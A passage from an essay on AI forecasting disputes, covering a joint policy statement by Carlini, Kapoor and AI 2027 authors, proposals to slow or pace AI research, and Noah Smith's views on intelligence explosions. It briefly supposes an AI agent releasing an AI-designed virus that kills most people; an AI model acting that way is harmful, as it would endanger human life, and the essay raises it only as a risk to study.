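Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, organised the two camps' joint article, which Asterisk published on 12 November 2025. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where Carlini, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team helped look for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, the group found none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

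Kapoor and colleagues accept these policies despite their different forecasts:

- AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test systems during training as well as at the end of it.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.
- Governments should have enough technical expertise to follow the industry and to coordinate defences that AI companies can't build by themselves.
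- Nobody should give current AI systems independent control over nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
- Researchers should work on alignment, and developers should also have controls that would still work if alignment failed.
- Governments should help useful AI spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible.

They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

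Much of this list requires research that would be misdirected on a broad reading of step 4. Auditing during training means examining systems before any customer has adopted them, and the critics explicitly support investment in aligning future systems. *AI 2027* endorses diffusion and accepts that AI will remain a normal technology until it approaches "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can. Until then, the critics' questions about adoption are worth asking on either view.

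The agreement doesn't cover how to divide a research budget or whether to take the most contested measures, such as slowing AI research or restricting open models. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project went much further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes three means of doing this: slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. The critics already support transparency and oppose concentrated power, so the dispute is over slowing the research.

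Some policy researchers look for preparations that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, recommends such steps, which would let the US government slow automated AI research if necessary. They wrote it in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had called for tools to control the pace of this research. They acknowledge substantial uncertainty, and hope that good preparation would let AI spread more widely than it does today.

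Policies are also much harder to carry out than to agree on, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the measures that both sides accept to be a huge challenge in practice. That may be the best argument for having the next researcher study how auditors can gain access to training runs rather than write another scenario.

### Noah Smith's argument

In November 2026, the economist Noah Smith questioned in Noahpinion whether people concerned with AI safety should be arguing about an intelligence explosion at all. He grants that one would be enormously important, but he thinks that if it is possible, it will happen, and people can do little to affect the outcome. Halving the pace of progress might move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would require a complete halt, which he considers impossible because every advance gives somebody a competitive edge. He also expects alignment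 research to fall behind as soon as progress becomes explosive.

Smith underrates the value of a delay. A delay from 2032 to 2037 roughly doubles the time left and would let negotiators finish the eight-year treaty in the earlier example. People would also build the AI system that starts the explosion, and how well they align it and who controls it could affect everything that follows. If Smith is right that nothing done before the explosion can matter, then research on it is pointless, but slow adoption would not be the reason.

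He also argues that steady progress may be just as dangerous. AI improved greatly at mathematics in about three years, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects that, at this rate, AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. The term is loose enough that in July Noahpinion had described the explosion as already under way, while remarking how little daily life had changed.

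Smith doubts that a smooth rise in capability will bring smooth economic change. He cites studies of electrification and computerised machines to argue that once a technology becomes useful enough for a job, its adoption for that job is soon complete. At least within a single industry, this conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no capability threshold will have sudden effects. The two views are easier to reconcile across a whole economy, because many sudden changes at different times can add up to a gradual one.

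Smith's argument helps the critics by suggesting that researchers shouldn't organise their work around a single speculative event, but it doesn't support the diffusion objection. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's article, Smith sees a substantial chance that viruses designed by AI will kill most people within a decade or two, whether a person or an AI agent releases them. That danger requires neither an intelligence explosion nor wide adoption of AI. Defenders who study such dangers could therefore accept Smith's argument and continue most of their research, as long as its usefulness doesn't depend on an explosion.
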